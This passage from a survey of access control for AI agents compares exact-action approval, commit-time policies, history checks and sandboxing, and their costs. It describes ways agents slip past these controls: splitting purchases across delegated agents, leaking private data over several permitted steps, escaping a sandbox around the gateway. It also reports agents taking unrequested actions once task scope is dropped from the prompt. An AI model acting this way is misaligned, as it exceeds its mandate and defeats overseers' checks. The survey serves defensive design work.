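Rashidi lists errors by policy authors as a research gap because every enforcement mechanism in the review assumes an honest author. DelegateGuard's experiment is a useful exception, although Tran-Truong and colleagues chose the errors themselves rather than observing companies write policies.

Tools also change after someone has written a policy. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that starts forwarding data to another company while its name and arguments stay the same, so an action digest of those arguments wouldn't change. They propose effect contracts, which describe what a tool may read, send and alter. Developers would have to compare these contracts between versions, and many services don't let outsiders inspect their code.

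ASU lets a company postpone some of this work. Kodathala and colleagues have the approver review every call to a tool that has no schema, with a warning on the card. This is safer than guessing, but each tool the company hasn't described adds more approvals.

### Lost and delayed work

The checks are fast. DelegateGuard's takes one or two microseconds, CommitGate adds less than a millisecond on average, and ASU's gateway takes about seven milliseconds per approval. Refusals cause more delay, because the agent has to prepare the action again and may need a new approval.

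Narrower policies avoid some refusals. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, a single version counter for a whole service refused nine harmless cases, while checking the facts each action depended on allowed all nine. If several agents need to change the same record, all but one may still have to start again.

Uncertain outcomes cause a different kind of delay. Suppose a refund of 12.00 times out when the day's refund budget is nearly used up. Zhou and Zhang explain that if the software releases the money it set aside, another agent may spend it even though the first refund went through. If the software keeps the money reserved, it may delay a valid refund unnecessarily. Some services can resolve the uncertainty by cancelling the request or reporting whether it succeeded, but otherwise someone has to investigate.

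### Decisions by people

ASU's gateway would need about 0.7 seconds of computing time in total for a hundred refunds. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw an action's exact arguments typically took 23.4 seconds to decide. At that speed, a supervisor would need about 39 minutes for the hundred refunds, not counting interruptions, and would pass the point where Anthropic's testers were catching only about 5% of dangerous commands.

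A less repetitive workload needs fewer approvals. On 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, ASU required an average of 0.75 approvals per task, ranging from 0.3 to 1.6 by task type. The agents completed every task, but the approvers were simulated, so the result is weak evidence about delays or mistaken refusals in an office.

Zhou and Zhang suggest asking once for a group of calls that carry out the same decision. One card could cover a refund and the email that tells the customer about it. They also suggest that an agent look for a plan that fits its existing permission before it asks for more. If A(π) is the authority that a plan π needs and G is the authority already granted, the agent should look for an adequate plan with

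A(π) ⊆ G.

For example, an agent could check an order total in the shop's own records instead of sending the customer's file to an outside analysis service. Sending the file might require an extra approval that the task itself doesn't need.

For the shop, the cheapest arrangement is to let a rule decide ordinary refunds and give a supervisor the unusual ones.

### What an exact match can't settle

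Suppose a customer sends a convincing fake photo of a damaged item. The card shows the correct amount and account, the supervisor approves, and the shop pays a refund it doesn't owe. Kodathala and colleagues put this case outside ASU's scope because the approver knowingly accepted an action that the card described accurately. They call an independent, exact approval necessary but not sufficient. Fatmi limits Faramesh's scope in a similar way.

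Agents can also take harmless-looking actions that nobody requested. Rashidi cites a benchmark in which Claude Code's rate of such actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1% after researchers removed an explicit statement of the task's scope from the prompt. Each action was within the agent's permissions, so a broad grant would have allowed it. Exact approval gives someone the chance to refuse, although Yan found that people approve many of these actions.

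**Sequences.** A series of actions can be unacceptable even when each action is acceptable on its own. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user wants one item, but an agent delegates the purchase to two others, each with permission to buy one, and the user ends up with two. ASU limits the number and total value of actions within a ten-minute period, and CapLease makes delegated agents share one budget. Both methods work for quantities that software can add up.

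A commit-time policy can prevent some harmful combinations of actions by checking for the earlier action before allowing the later one. For example, it can block a refund if staff have already sent a replacement. This works only if someone foresaw the combination. It wouldn't help with an agent that reads private data in one permitted step and reveals part of it in another. For that case, Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend checking the content of what leaves the company, or adding a trusted step that approves its release.

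Zhou and Zhang note that a tool can use further resources, pass data to another service or schedule something for later. The enforcement point may therefore compare the first call correctly with what was approved but miss the actions that follow.

Both designs have to rely on confinement for most of their protection against later effects. CXI, for example, places limits on files, network access and other processes. ASU's threat model excludes programs that escape a sandbox and reach a protected resource without going through the gateway.

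### When other controls are enough

Zhou and Zhang's November 2026 survey covers four areas of agent access control: writing policies, identity and delegation, enforcement on actions and resources, and control of information flow. It places SUDP, which grants one use of an exact operation, under delegation. This fits because binding permission to an exact operation lets one component pass a decision to another without broadening what it permits. When no decision is passed between components, simpler controls may work as well.

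A call policy checks the tool and its arguments against rules. It is enough without binding if the rules accept only suitable calls and run at the moment of execution. For example, if the refund tool compares the amount and account with the order just before paying, there is no earlier permission for anyone to alter or reuse, though the tool still needs to record which refunds it has paid. Binding becomes useful when a supervisor approves the refund an hour earlier, or when a separate service approves it and the payment system has to rely on that approval.

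History checks look at how actions relate to each other. The survey describes VIGIL, which checks the order of events and how values move between tool calls. Such a check suits a rule like "never email outsiders after reading payroll data." Exact approval of each email would add little if the history check already blocks the bad combinations. However, the check needs data on every relevant event, and it can't verify whether a supervisor approved 12.00 or 1,200.00 unless someone supplies that decision.

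Confining a coding agent to a sandbox may be enough protection while it edits and tests a disposable copy of a project, with no access to secrets or outside connections. Asking the developer to approve each command would mostly waste their time. Publishing the result affects systems outside the sandbox, so at that point it is worth requiring permission for one exact version of the code.

Nobody has measured how much each layer adds in such a setup. Rashidi found that none of the five isolation papers or six access-control papers in the review compared the two approaches on a shared benchmark. A company deciding whether to add binding to a good sandbox therefore has to work from its own list of the effects an agent can have outside the sandbox.
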